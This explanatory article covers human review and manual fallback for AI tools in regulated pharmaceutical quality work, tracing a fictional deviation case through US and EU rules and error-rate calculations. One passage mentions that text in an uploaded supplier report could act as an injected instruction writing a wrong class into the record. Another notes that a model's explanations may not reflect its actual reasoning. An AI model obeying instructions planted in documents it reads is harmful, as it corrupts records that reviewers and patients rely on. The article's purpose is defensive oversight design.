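# Human review and manual fallback when AI is wrong or unavailable in regulated quality work

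## Quality records, AI suggestions and the two ways they fail

Companies that make medicines and medical devices must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in the United States), the legal rules for making them consistently and safely. Much of the daily work this requires is record-keeping. When a machine runs too hot or a pharmacist complains of a broken seal, someone has to write down what happened, judge how serious it was, find the cause and show that the fix worked. This work is called quality operations.

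Manufacturers already use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft procedures and support investigations, according to the trade news outlet BioSpace. These systems sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer at all. A qualified person therefore reviews each AI output before it enters the record, and a complete manual procedure is kept ready for when the AI is unavailable.

### The quality unit and its records

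US law requires every drug maker to have a quality control unit. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), gives this unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, finished drugs and every procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, prefers the name "quality unit". According to the FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), firms usually divide the work between quality control, which tests materials and judges batches, and quality assurance (QA), which approves procedures, reviews records and looks for trends.

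A quality record is a document or database entry that the rules require as evidence of how a firm made, tested or investigated a product. Under the European Commission's *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013), manufacturing records must show that staff took every required step and that the product came out as expected. Tests on the finished product can't show all this on their own. A dissolution test, which measures how fast a capsule releases its drug, destroys the capsule, so a laboratory tests only a few from each batch. The firm releases the rest based on evidence that staff made them the same way.

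The person who releases a batch therefore decides largely from documents. In the EU, a Qualified Person, an expert with personal legal duties, must certify each batch before sale. In the United States, the quality unit must review and approve the production records before release, under the eCFR's *Production record review*. If a record is wrong, the release decision is based on an inaccurate account of how the batch was made.

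In June 2024, Glenmark Pharmaceuticals recalled 114 batches of extended-release potassium chloride capsules, according to the California Department of Public Health's *California Drug Recall Information Sheet* (2024). The capsules had failed dissolution tests. Too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heartbeat and lead to cardiac arrest, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class (HMP Global Learning Network, *Hypokalemia Capsules Under Class I Recall*, 2024). A year later, the FDA (2025) sent the firm a warning letter for failing to investigate such failures thoroughly. According to the trade site Qvents, Glenmark had blamed the particle size of the active ingredient, although batches made from the same lots of that ingredient gave inconsistent results. A 2021 process change later emerged as a possible cause. The case doesn't show how much sooner a better investigation would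 have stopped the capsules, but while the wrong cause is on file, the process actually at fault may go on making product.

### One deviation, from report to closure

A deviation is a recorded departure from an approved procedure or specification. The fictional example below follows the sequence of steps in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026), a position paper from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Most of the detail on each step comes from WHO's *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), non-binding guidance for vaccine makers.

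A plant fills capsules with small pellets whose coating releases the drug slowly. While a machine sprays on the coating, the pellets must stay between 40 and 46 °C. One night they sit at 49 °C for 22 minutes before an operator notices.

In the report, the operator records what happened, when and where, and who found it. An AI system may suggest a clean description based on the operator's notes and the machine's log.

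**Severity class.** A quality specialist must now classify the deviation as minor, major or critical. In WHO's scheme, it is minor if it affects no quality attribute, critical process parameter or critical equipment. It is major if it affects one of these but harm to patients is unlikely, and critical if harm is highly probable. Coating temperature may change how fast the drug is released, so this plant treats it as a critical parameter and the deviation is at least major. An AI system may suggest the class after comparing the report with earlier cases. This comparison is useful because WHO would treat a recurring minor deviation as major, and people forget earlier cases.

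A deviation classified as minor normally needs a correction and a database entry, whereas a major one also needs a root-cause investigation. At one drug firm, managers bypassed the quality unit and downgraded deviations involving discoloured tablets to "minor", avoiding that investigation. The trade article *Management circumvents Quality Department in Deviation Classification* discusses the FDA's warning letter to the firm.

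To contain the problem, the shift lead quarantines the batch and takes the coating machine out of use. QA approves these steps beforehand if it can, or as soon as possible afterwards. An AI system may suggest which other batches to hold.

**Root-cause analysis.** The investigator uses the "5 Whys" method, asking "why?" of each answer in turn. The pellets overheated because an air valve stuck open, and the valve stuck because its seal had worn out. Nobody had replaced the seal because the maintenance plan calls for a yearly inspection, and the machine's running hours have doubled since the plan was written. The operator also reacted slowly, but the European Commission expects firms to justify a finding of human error and to make sure first that they haven't overlooked a fault in the process or system. US law also requires the investigator to look at other batches that the same fault may have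 affected. An AI system may suggest a likely cause based on laboratory results, maintenance logs and past deviations.

**CAPA.** The investigator then proposes corrective and preventive action (CAPA), the work that fixes a problem's cause and stops it recurring. For the coating machine, the corrective part is a new seal and inspections scheduled by running hours. The preventive part is the same inspections for the plant's two other coating machines, which haven't failed. An AI system may draft the whole plan.

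**Approval and closure.** The quality unit approves the plan before anyone carries it out. Some months later, someone checks whether the temperature has stayed in range and documents the result. Because that wait can be long, WHO allows a firm to move the actions into a separate CAPA system and close the deviation earlier. The quality unit also decides what happens to the quarantined batch.

The approver has to be someone other than the investigator, a principle auditors call separation of duties. Rombach and colleagues present this as a requirement but cite no clause for it. Official texts address the matter through the quality unit's independence from production. In the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q7 on good manufacturing practice for active pharmaceutical ingredients* (2015), that independence is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and keep quality decisions unbiased,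 so whoever makes the final decision should have no production duties. The FDA accepts one person in both roles only in very limited circumstances, and then recommends that another qualified person periodically review the quality work.

In the coating case, the investigator has spent two weeks on the worn seal and would like to close the file, while a colleague new to it may ask why no alarm sounded at 47 °C. An investigator from production also has a stake in the answer, since retraining one operator costs less than rewriting a maintenance plan. A second reader can still miss problems. The FDA (2026) told the manufacturer CareFusion 213 that deficient investigations had persisted there without its quality unit noticing. AI drafting adds a further weakness, because if the investigator and approver both start from the same generated account, both may sign without either having looked at the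 evidence afresh.

### Suggestion and entry

Everything the AI system produces along this route is a suggestion, meaning a classification, draft or recommendation that nobody has yet accepted into a quality record. A suggestion has no standing, so a wrong one can appear in a side panel and disappear without affecting the batch. An entry is a statement that someone has made on the firm's behalf. The software logs later changes to it in an audit trail, a protected log of who changed a record, what they changed, when and why. For batch records, the eCFR's *Batch production and control records* requires firms to check the copied master record for accuracy, date it and sign it.

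The two texts may be identical word for word, but a qualified person has vouched for the second. That distinction was lost at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small US firm that received an FDA warning letter in April 2026. BioSpace reported that FDA investigators found the company had used AI to generate operating procedures, product specifications and master batch records without adequate review by its quality unit.

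### Wrong output

A suggestion can be wrong in several ways. It can state something false, as when the draft description of the coating deviation gives 2 minutes at 49 °C but the log has 22. It can give the wrong class, such as "minor" instead of "major". It can also leave something out, such as a second batch that ran through the same machine the next morning.

Omissions are the hardest of these to see. A reviewer can check each sentence of a draft against the log, but that won't show what the draft left out. For example, when investigators asked Purolea why it had not done process validation, the required proof that a process reliably yields good product, staff replied that the AI agent had never identified the requirement.

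Software catches few of these errors because it mostly checks form. Rombach and colleagues describe a design in which the workflow software gives a language model the deviation report, extracts from the relevant procedures and the severity classes of past cases. The software accepts only one of three words in return, prompts the model again if it gets anything else, and checks that "critical" triggers a notice to the authorities. If the model returns "minor" for the overheated pellets, every check passes. The three researchers advocate this kind of design, but they don't think formal methods alone can verify whether a CAPA addresses the root cause, which would be the most useful test.

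### Missing output

At other times the AI gives no usable suggestion. In an outage, the vendor's service or the plant's own network goes down, and every open deviation loses AI support at once. The model may also refuse a single request. For example, a vaccine plant's report of a failed detoxification step might conceivably trigger a filter meant to stop people from making poisons. Finally, a vendor may withdraw the model version that the firm tested and approved, and the firm won't know how well the successor works for its own use.

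A model may also return "undecided", and its designers may well have intended this. Rombach and colleagues favour a statistical method called conformal prediction for this purpose. The system returns a set of classes large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time on average, provided that new cases resemble those used to tune the system. If the set holds a single class, the system suggests it, and if it holds both "major" and "critical", the case goes to a person. This is the mildest form of missing output because the system flags it and it usually affects one case at a time.

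In all these situations the duty stays where it was. The pellets still overheated, and the law still requires an investigation.

### The two controls

In the review step, a qualified person accepts, edits or rejects an AI suggestion before it affects the record. This step guards against wrong output. For the coating deviation, the reviewer opens the machine log, sees 22 minutes, corrects the draft and changes the class to "major". The step's value depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers correct or reject. An arrangement in which a person makes or confirms a decision informed by AI output is also called "human-in-the-loop".

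The manual path is the complete procedure for doing the same work without the AI, and staff use it when the AI produces no output. WHO's 2013 guidance describes the whole deviation workflow without AI, including a decision tree for the severity class and a remark that a simple matrix can serve as the database. A written procedure also needs people who can still carry it out and who have access to the logs and old files that the AI system previously searched for them.

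A firm needs both careful reviewers and a manual path, because each covers a failure that the other does not. If the vendor's service goes down and there is no manual path, reviewers who know how to judge a draft have no draft to judge, and deviations queue up unclassified while batches wait in quarantine. If the firm has an excellent manual path but its reviewers click "accept" without reading, they can miss a deviation wrongly classified as "minor". Staff switch to the manual path when they notice that the AI is absent, and a well-written but wrong report doesn't alert them, so the batch moves on towards release.

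The firm could close that second gap by having people work through every case by hand and compare their results with the AI's. That would catch many errors, but doing the work twice would remove most of the reason for buying the system.

Human review and manual fallback also depend on each other. A reviewer who rejects an AI suggestion outright must classify the deviation unaided, as they would if the AI were unavailable. Conversely, if badly designed software sets an empty severity field to "minor" by default, an outage can produce a plausible but wrong classification that no one chose, and only a reviewer who checks it against the log will find it.

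## What the rules say about human review and system failure

Regulators wrote most of the rules on human review and manual fallback before AI systems drafted any quality records. The rules differ in legal force. Regulations are binding and use "shall". Guidance, which usually uses "should", describes how inspectors interpret the law, and a firm may depart from it if it can defend another way of reaching the same result. Consultation drafts are not binding, but firms plan around them because they may become guidance.

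Most of these texts cover human review in some detail, but few cover systems that stop working. The latest European draft drops the clearest requirement on system failure.

### United States

The US regulations contain nothing specific to AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026). A manufacturer has to justify and defend an AI tool as it would any other control. For medicines, this means meeting the binding requirements in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 211).

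Section 211.22 gives the quality unit the power to approve or reject procedures and specifications, whoever or whatever drafted them. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, notes that the FDA cited paragraph (c) in its warning letter to Purolea. Section 211.192 requires the record review before release and obliges the firm to investigate any unexplained discrepancy thoroughly, even if the batch is already on sale.

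Section 211.68 comes closest to a rule on AI output. Firms must check a computer system's inputs and outputs for accuracy, and the amount of checking depends on how complex and reliable the system is. The rule dates from when computers stored formulas and batch records, but it fits a language model that suggests severity classes. Such a model is complex, and its reliability on the firm's own deviations is unknown at first. On a plain reading, the firm should therefore begin by checking every output and may check fewer once it has evidence that the model is reliable. The section gives no figure for how much evidence is enough.

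The same section requires a backup of the data in the system. After an outage at the capsule plant, the old deviation records would still exist, but nothing in section 211.68 requires the plant to have a procedure for classifying new deviations without the tool.

Part 11, which covers electronic records and signatures, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that log when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. Later changes may not hide earlier entries. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. These requirements apply to records, so if the AI suggests the class "minor" in a side panel and the reviewer enters "major", the audit trail may well start with "major". An inspector could then see who chose the class but not that the reviewer had corrected the AI. A firm that wants to know how often its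 reviewers catch AI errors therefore has to save the AI's suggestions as well as the reviewers' entries.

Device makers come under a different regulation, 21 CFR Part 820. Since February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device companies. ISO 13485 requires a firm to validate the software it uses in its quality system, which means documenting proof that the software does what the firm needs. The firm must do this before first use, and again after changes where appropriate, with an effort that matches the risk.

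The FDA guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, finalised in September 2025, explains how much proof the agency expects. A firm identifies what each software function is for, judges whether a failure could put patients at risk, and tests the risky functions most thoroughly. The firm may test less where later controls, including people, would catch the error. European regulators have proposed a similar allowance, with conditions.

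### Annex 11 and the manual alternative

In Europe, the main text on computers is the European Commission's *Annex 11*, which came into operation in June 2011. It gives guidance on interpreting the binding GMP directives. Its opening principle is that when a computer system replaces manual work, quality shouldn't fall and the overall risk of the process shouldn't rise.

Clause 6 calls for an additional check, by a second operator or validated software, on critical data entered by hand. This guards against typing errors but doesn't obviously cover a wrong value that the software supplied and a person accepted. Under Clause 9, the firm decides through a risk assessment whether a system needs an audit trail, but it should document the reason whenever someone changes or deletes GMP data.

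Clause 16 is the clearest statement on manual fallback in any of these rules. Firms should have a way to keep critical processes running if the computer system supporting them breaks down, "e.g. a manual or alternative system". The time needed to switch should reflect the risk, and firms should document and test the arrangements.

If the capsule plant relies on an AI tool to classify deviations and the vendor's service fails, then under clause 16 the plant should already have a written way to classify the overheated pellets without the tool, perhaps a decision tree like WHO's. It should also have worked out how soon staff must start using that method and have a record of a successful test.

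The clause leaves the plant to decide whether deviation handling is a critical process, though a tool that only suggests a class can still count as "supporting" such a process. It does not set how often to repeat the test or who should take part. A plant could test the procedure once, with the two specialists who wrote it, and keep the result on file for ten years. Its records would show a tested fallback even if nobody on the night shift by then had ever used it.

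For animal medicines, GMP requirements on computer systems are now law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025), which has applied since 16 July 2026, includes an annex on computerised systems. Requirements that used to read "should" now read "shall", according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. Manufacturers may still take another approach, but only if they can justify that it meets the same objectives.

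### What the 2025 revision does with that duty

On 7 July 2025, European inspectors and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates agree on common standards, opened a consultation on three texts. These are new versions of the documentation chapter and Annex 11, and a new Annex 22 on AI (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*, 2025).

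PIC/S's draft revision of *Annex 11* is far longer than the 2011 text, but none of its 17 sections is about business continuity. The draft also drops the phrase "manual or alternative system". The nearest replacement is clause 15.7, on disaster recovery, in the section on security.

| | Clause 16 (2011) | Clause 15.7 (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A system that supports a critical process breaks down | A disaster affects a data centre, server, computer, infrastructure or data |
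| What the firm has ready | Provisions to keep the process going, such as a manual or alternative system | A disaster recovery plan |
| How fast | A switching time based on risk | A defined recovery time, where applicable |
| Evidence | Documented and tested | Tested, and available during and after the disaster |

Clause 16 covers continuing work while the system is down, while clause 15.7 mainly covers restoring the system. They overlap because the recovery plan in clause 15.7 should "where applicable" ensure continuity of operation. A firm could do that with a manual procedure, but it could also meet clause 15.7 with a second data centre and no manual procedure.

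Some of the failures described earlier aren't disasters in this sense. The servers are still running when the vendor withdraws the model version that the plant tested, or when the model refuses to process one report. Under Clause 7.5 of the draft, the vendor contract should include an exit strategy that leaves the firm in control of its data, and it should give the firm a chance to test new versions before release. These terms would protect the capsule plant's records of old deviations and might give it some warning of a change, but they wouldn't cover how to classify a deviation on the day the old model disappears.

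An inspector could still question the manual fallback under clause 2.8, which repeats the principle that replacing manual work shouldn't increase the overall risk. If specialists could always classify a deviation before the plant bought the tool, but now can't when the tool is down, the risk has arguably increased. This is a weaker basis than clause 16 because the inspector has to argue the point rather than cite an explicit requirement, as they once could.

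The drafters don't explain why they removed the clause. They say the revision is meant to keep up with changes in regulation and manufacturing, clarify expectations and remove ambiguity. They may regard disaster recovery as sufficient, or expect firms to cover the rest through risk management. The 2011 clause still applies while the revision is a draft.

The draft is much stricter about audit trails. The system should log every manual user interaction, including who made a change, when, and the old and new values. It should also prompt the user for the reason, which Part 11 does not require. No user should be able to edit the log. But as under Part 11, the log is based on what people do in the system, so a suggestion that the reviewer discarded may not be recorded.

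### Draft Annex 22: which AI it covers

PIC/S's *Annex 22* supplements Annex 11 for systems that contain AI models. It applies to critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that were trained on data and are both static (they don't keep learning while in use) and deterministic (they always return the same output for the same input).

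A large language model usually fails the last condition. It builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a list weighted by probability, so it can classify the same deviation report as "minor" one time and "major" the next. The draft therefore excludes generative AI and large language models, and adds that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A firm can reduce the variation by making the model always pick the most probable piece, but the model would still be excluded, because the draft rules out large language models by name as well as models whose output varies for the same input.

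The draft bars language models from critical work and makes no exception for cases where a specialist checks every output. In non-critical work, a firm may use a language model if qualified and trained staff are responsible for checking that its outputs suit the intended use. The draft calls this a human-in-the-loop.

So it matters a great deal whether classifying a deviation is a critical application, and the draft doesn't settle this. One can argue that it is, because wrongly classifying the deviation as minor could let the overheated pellets move towards release without an investigation. One can also argue that the impact is only indirect, because a specialist confirms the class and the quality unit decides on the batch. A deviation report drafted by AI raises the same question about data integrity. In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering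 (ISPE, 2025) complained that "direct impact" was undefined and warned that firms might interpret it too cautiously. It also objected to sorting uses into only two classes, since risk comes in degrees.

There are good technical reasons for the bar. Drapeau goes through four of the draft's own controls and finds each hard to apply to a language model that a vendor trained and hosts:

- A firm must show that the model never saw the test cases in training, but it usually can't inspect the training data.
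- The system should record which features of the input led to the result. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its answer that doesn't describe how it arrived at it.
- The system should log a confidence score. A language model's probabilities measure how likely the wording is, and a fluent, highly probable sentence can be false.
- The firm must control changes to the model, yet the vendor may alter it without the firm noticing.

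ISPE argues that the bar would hold back innovation and that firms should be free to use any model they can justify through risk assessment. Drapeau adds that GMP has always relied on people, who vary. Firms train and test operators and make a named person accountable for the decision, but nobody requires an operator to give the same answer every day. He would treat the person and the AI system as one unit and test whether together they do a specific task well enough.

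The disagreement is over whether a person checking the output can make up for what the firm can't know about the model. Drapeau acknowledges that this is difficult, because an operator filling vials can watch the process, while a reviewer sees only a finished text and has to notice what is wrong with it.

### Testing the model or monitoring the reviewer

For the models it allows, the draft requires firms to divide the cases into subgroups where relevant (clause 3.2). A subgroup might be a site, a piece of equipment or a level of defect severity. A classifier that gets 95% of all deviations right may still get most of the critical ones wrong if these are rare, and the overall average would not show this.

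Testing by subgroup takes more cases, because each subgroup has to be large enough for a reliable result (clause 5.2). Suppose the capsule plant has 30 critical deviations on file and the model classifies all of them correctly. A model that gets one critical deviation in ten wrong would still have about a 4% chance of doing this (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times), so the plant can be fairly sure only that the error rate is below roughly 10%. To be as sure that the rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 critical deviations without a mistake, and few plants have that many.

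The draft allows a firm in this position to test less and rely on its reviewers. Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply where a model informs a human decision and the firm has reduced its testing. The firm must then write the reviewer's responsibility into the description of the model's intended use, which an expert in the process approves before acceptance testing begins. It must monitor the reviewers' training and consistent performance "like any other manual process" and keep records of the review. Reviewers may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the firm tested the model.

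*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes this as a trade in which the firm may test the model less and the reviewer becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. In his experience the second half is harder, because most teams know how to test software but have little practice showing that a person reviews consistently.

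The draft doesn't specify how to monitor a reviewer. Drapeau suggests a comparison with sterile filling, where operators run the whole process with a nutrient medium in place of the product, so that any microbes that get in will grow. At the capsule plant, the quality unit could slip deviation reports with known errors into the normal queue and count how many each specialist catches. One report might understate how long the pellets overheated, and another might cite a maintenance report that doesn't exist. Drapeau recommends running such tests under realistic time pressure and repeating them whenever the AI system, its version or the task changes, because each result applies only to the combination tested.

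ISPE objected to clause 10.5 as too prescriptive and preferred to let automated monitoring identify the cases that need an expert.

The trade works only if reviewers catch the errors that testing would have revealed. Nothing in the draft supports that assumption with data.

### A measured baseline and an "undecided" class

Under clause 4.3, the pass mark for the model should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The firm therefore has to know how well its people do the job already. (The clause refers to point 2.7 of the draft Annex 11 for this principle, but the matching point is 2.8.)

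Drapeau suspects that almost nobody knows their own specialists' error rate. At the capsule plant, the quality unit might take 200 closed deviations and have two experienced specialists classify each one independently, without seeing the original class. Where the two agree with each other but not with the original class, the original was probably wrong. If that happens in 16 cases, the plant's specialists have an error rate of about 8%, and the model must do at least as well. Many firms might find this uncomfortable, since it would record how often their past classifications were wrong.

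ISPE argued that a direct comparison is sometimes impossible because an AI tool may change the process. For example, a model that reads every old deviation before suggesting a class does something no specialist had time to do. If a specialist confirms each suggestion, the fair comparison is between the specialist alone and the specialist with the AI, and testing the model by itself would measure neither.

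Clause 9.2 covers cases where the model is unsure. The firm should set a threshold for the model's confidence score. If the score is very low, the firm should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a class, though this is not required. Conformal prediction, which Rombach and colleagues favour, is one way to do it.

The firm needs a manual path for "undecided" cases even if the AI system never goes down. The confidence threshold determines how often staff use that path. With a high threshold, the model classifies fewer uncertain cases and specialists classify more deviations themselves, which keeps them in practice but saves less time. A confidence score is useful only if it reflects how often the model is right, and a model can give a wrong answer a high score when a deviation is unlike any in its training data. The draft addresses this risk separately in clause 10.4, under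 which the firm should regularly check whether incoming cases still resemble those it planned for.

Draft Annex 22 has no clause on what to do when a model is unavailable. Its section on operation covers changes to the model, unauthorised changes, performance, incoming data and human review. But the rules on change would sometimes cause an outage themselves. If the vendor replaces the model, the firm should document the change and decide whether to test again (clause 10.1). A careful firm would stop using the tool until it had done so, and its staff would have to classify deviations by hand. Since Annex 22 supplements Annex 11, the duty to prepare for such an outage would have to come from Annex 11, but the revised version no longer states it.

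### Where the drafts stand

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. At a meeting in February 2026, the European Medicines Agency reported about 1,300 comments on Annex 22 and said it expected to publish the final document by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). Industry associations at the meeting asked for the option of using language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position on these points.

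EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in a closed session on the second. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page, the agency was still considering the consultation results and wanted advice on guardrails, meaning technical measures that detect or block bad output. It asked whether guardrails can reliably stop made-up data, how much human oversight a firm still needs when it has them, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. The published questions cover guardrails that fail and guardrails outside the manufacturer's control, but not how a plant should work when the model is unavailable.

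Drapeau thinks the workshop suggests that the requirements may become less strict, though he says this is his own interpretation. On 11 August 2026 he found no final text in the EU's GMP guide. Under their work plan, the inspectors were to send one to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year, which leaves little time for publication before 2027. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, the date of Bhandari's column in Pharmaceutical Online.

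### The AI Act and the joint principles

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a binding regulation, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

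Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and most quality software in a medicines plant isn't high-risk. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is part of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, and that product needs an independent assessment. Annex I doesn't include EU medicines law, so a tool that suggests severity classes for deviations falls outside Article 14.

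If the capsule plant used its deviation data to have an AI system rate individual operators, that might count as evaluating workers, which Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as a high-risk use under employment. A device maker whose product contains AI may have to meet Article 14's human oversight requirements for the product, but not for the software that handles its complaints.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes an agreement, still provisional in May, that postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amending law entered into force in July, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also narrows the term "safety component", so AI functions that merely assist users are not automatically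 high-risk if their failure wouldn't endanger health or safety.

EMA and the FDA also published ten joint principles of good AI practice in January 2026. They cover the whole life of a medicine, including manufacturing, but aren't binding, according to the Polish news site Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*. The headings include human-centred design, a clear context of use, risk-based performance assessment, and life-cycle management. None of the ten is about working without the AI. Their main use is to give both agencies a shared vocabulary, and EMA says the agencies are now working on a common glossary.

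### Following the rules and catching the errors

Legal texts are good evidence of what regulators expect, but they contain no measurements, and a firm can comply with a review rule while its reviewers miss important errors. Bhandari describes a European client whose AI tool read deviation reports, asked the reporter a few questions and proposed a risk class. The quality team had to approve every classification, the strictest form of review in clause 10.5, and each classification looked reasonable.

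A periodic review then compared the results by site and found that every deviation at one site had been rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model gave low scores to deviations that didn't contain words like "sterile". Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

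This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, and he gives no numbers. Testing the tool by site, as clause 3.2 would require, might well have exposed the problem before the reviewers saw any suggestions. The firm had approvals it could have shown an inspector for all those classifications, including the wrong ones.

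## How the review step works and how many errors pass it

Draft Annex 22 would have firms monitor their reviewers, but it leaves each firm to design the review step. That design determines whether a wrong suggestion can reach the record without anyone accepting it, and whether the firm can later work out how many wrong suggestions its reviewers let through.

### Holding the suggestion outside the record

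In a hold-and-release design, the software keeps each AI suggestion in a separate holding area until a reviewer releases it. The capsule plant could handle the overheated pellets like this:

1. The AI system reads the operator's report, the machine log and the severity procedure. It writes its suggestion, "minor", to the holding area. The severity field in the deviation record stays empty.
2. A quality specialist opens the suggestion on a screen that also shows the evidence, including that night's temperature log and the part of the procedure that defines the classes.
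3. The specialist accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion and gives a reason. Here the specialist changes "minor" to "major" and enters "duration misread".
4. The specialist signs, and the software copies the signed class into the record under the specialist's name.
5. The audit trail keeps the original suggestion, the model version, the specialist's change and reason, and the signature with its date and time.

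The plant needs the original suggestion so it can count its reviewers' corrections, and it needs the model version because a vendor's update can change the kinds of mistakes reviewers have to look for.

Review depends largely on the evidence the screen shows. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, lists what a reviewer of invoices and bank statements should see: the extracted value, the exact words in the source and their position on the page, any rule the software used to convert those words, a confidence score and the result of any consistency check. The reviewer can then tell whether the software misread a figure or read it correctly and converted it wrongly. The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no data on how many more errors reviewers catch this way.

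If the AI system also selects the evidence, the reviewer sees only what it found. A batch that ran through the coating machine the next morning won't appear beside the draft if the system never searched for it. The plant can avoid this by having ordinary software list every batch from the coating machine's records.

Software can also make it too easy to accept a suggestion. If rejecting it takes a typed reason and accepting it takes one click, a busy specialist has an incentive to accept. The plant could require an entry in both cases, such as the number of minutes over the limit, which the specialist would read from the log.

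Railway engineers use a similar design for signalling data. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), a human reviews every file that a language model writes and sends rejected files back to be redone before the project keeps them. The project plans to publish its rejection counts in a later paper, so this is evidence that the design is workable but not that it catches errors.

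### Why the AI account can't write to the record

The AI system's account should be able to read the evidence and write to the holding area, and do nothing else. If it can also write to the deviation record, the hold depends on the software behaving correctly. A bug, a wrong setting, or a sentence in an uploaded supplier report that the model mistakes for an instruction could put "minor" in the record before any reviewer had seen it. The audit trail would log the entry under a software account, with no person named who could answer an inspector's questions about it. Without permission to write to the record, any entry these faults caused would stay in the holding area.

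Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, apply this reasoning to AI agents in clinical trials. Their group includes staff from AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA. They rate a system by the actions its credentials and connections would allow if a control failed, including actions outside its planned workflow. Their score multiplies the system's level on a ten-step autonomy scale by factors for reversibility, transparency and effect on patients.

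On that scale, a tool that only recommends a severity class is at step 5. Multiplying by 1.25 for partial transparency and by another 1.25 for an indirect effect on patients gives a score of 7.8, which counts as moderate risk. A tool that can enter the class itself is at step 7. With the same two factors, and a third factor of 1.25 if its entries are only partly reversible, it scores 13.7, which counts as high risk. The group calls these multipliers illustrative, so the exact scores mean little, but the write permission alone moves the tool up a category.

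They also score the tool before giving any credit for human review. They argue that a firm has to validate the review as part of the workflow and can't call the tool low-risk just because a review exists. In their view, oversight is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to stop harm.

*Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI for monitoring manufacturing processes, also places a human oversight layer between the model and the layer that carries out decisions. Only people with the right role and qualifications may override the model, and the system logs each override.

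### Counting the errors that pass

Suppose the AI system handles N items and a share e of its suggestions is wrong. Reviewers correct a share d of the wrong ones, which is the catch rate. They also spoil a share f of the correct ones by changing them to something wrong. The number of errors that enter the record is then:

**N · e · (1 − d) + N · (1 − e) · f**

In an invented case with 1,000 deviations and an AI error rate of 5%, the AI system gets 50 wrong. With a catch rate of 70%, reviewers fix 35 of these and let 15 through. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 950 correct suggestions, that adds 9.5 errors on average, for a total of 24.5. A manual process with a 3% error rate would leave 30 errors.

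| Process (1,000 items) | AI error rate | Catch rate | Spoiled correct items | Errors in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | none used | none used | none | 30 |
| AI with review | 5% | 70% | 1% | 24.5 |
| AI with review | 5% | 59% | 1% | 30 |
| AI with review | 5% | 50% | 1% | 34.5 |
| AI with review | 10% | 70% | 1% | 39 |

The break-even catch rate is 59%, since 50 × 0.41 + 9.5 = 30. Below that rate, the plant's record would be more accurate without the tool. The comparison is fair only if the 3% manual error rate was measured after normal approval, because the AI figure was measured after review.

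Spoiled items make up 9.5 of the 24.5 errors, even though the rate is only 1%, because correct suggestions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. A plant that urges its reviewers to challenge everything may raise both the catch rate and f.

The break-even catch rate rises quickly as the AI system makes more mistakes. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on document work from financial services. The models got 88.9% right when classifying clients under a published regulation, a task that resembles choosing a severity class. At that error rate, reviewers would have to catch 81% of the errors to match the 3% manual process. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that AI extraction of data from published studies was 73% accurate on average, which would raise the break-even catch rate to 92%.

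The formula counts every error equally. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 deviations are critical and the AI system calls four of them "minor". At a 70% catch rate, about one of those four still enters the record as minor, which barely changes the total of 24.5. Lonkar would therefore set a separate limit for errors in critical fields, so that a good average can't offset them. The plant could do the same by running the formula for critical deviations alone.

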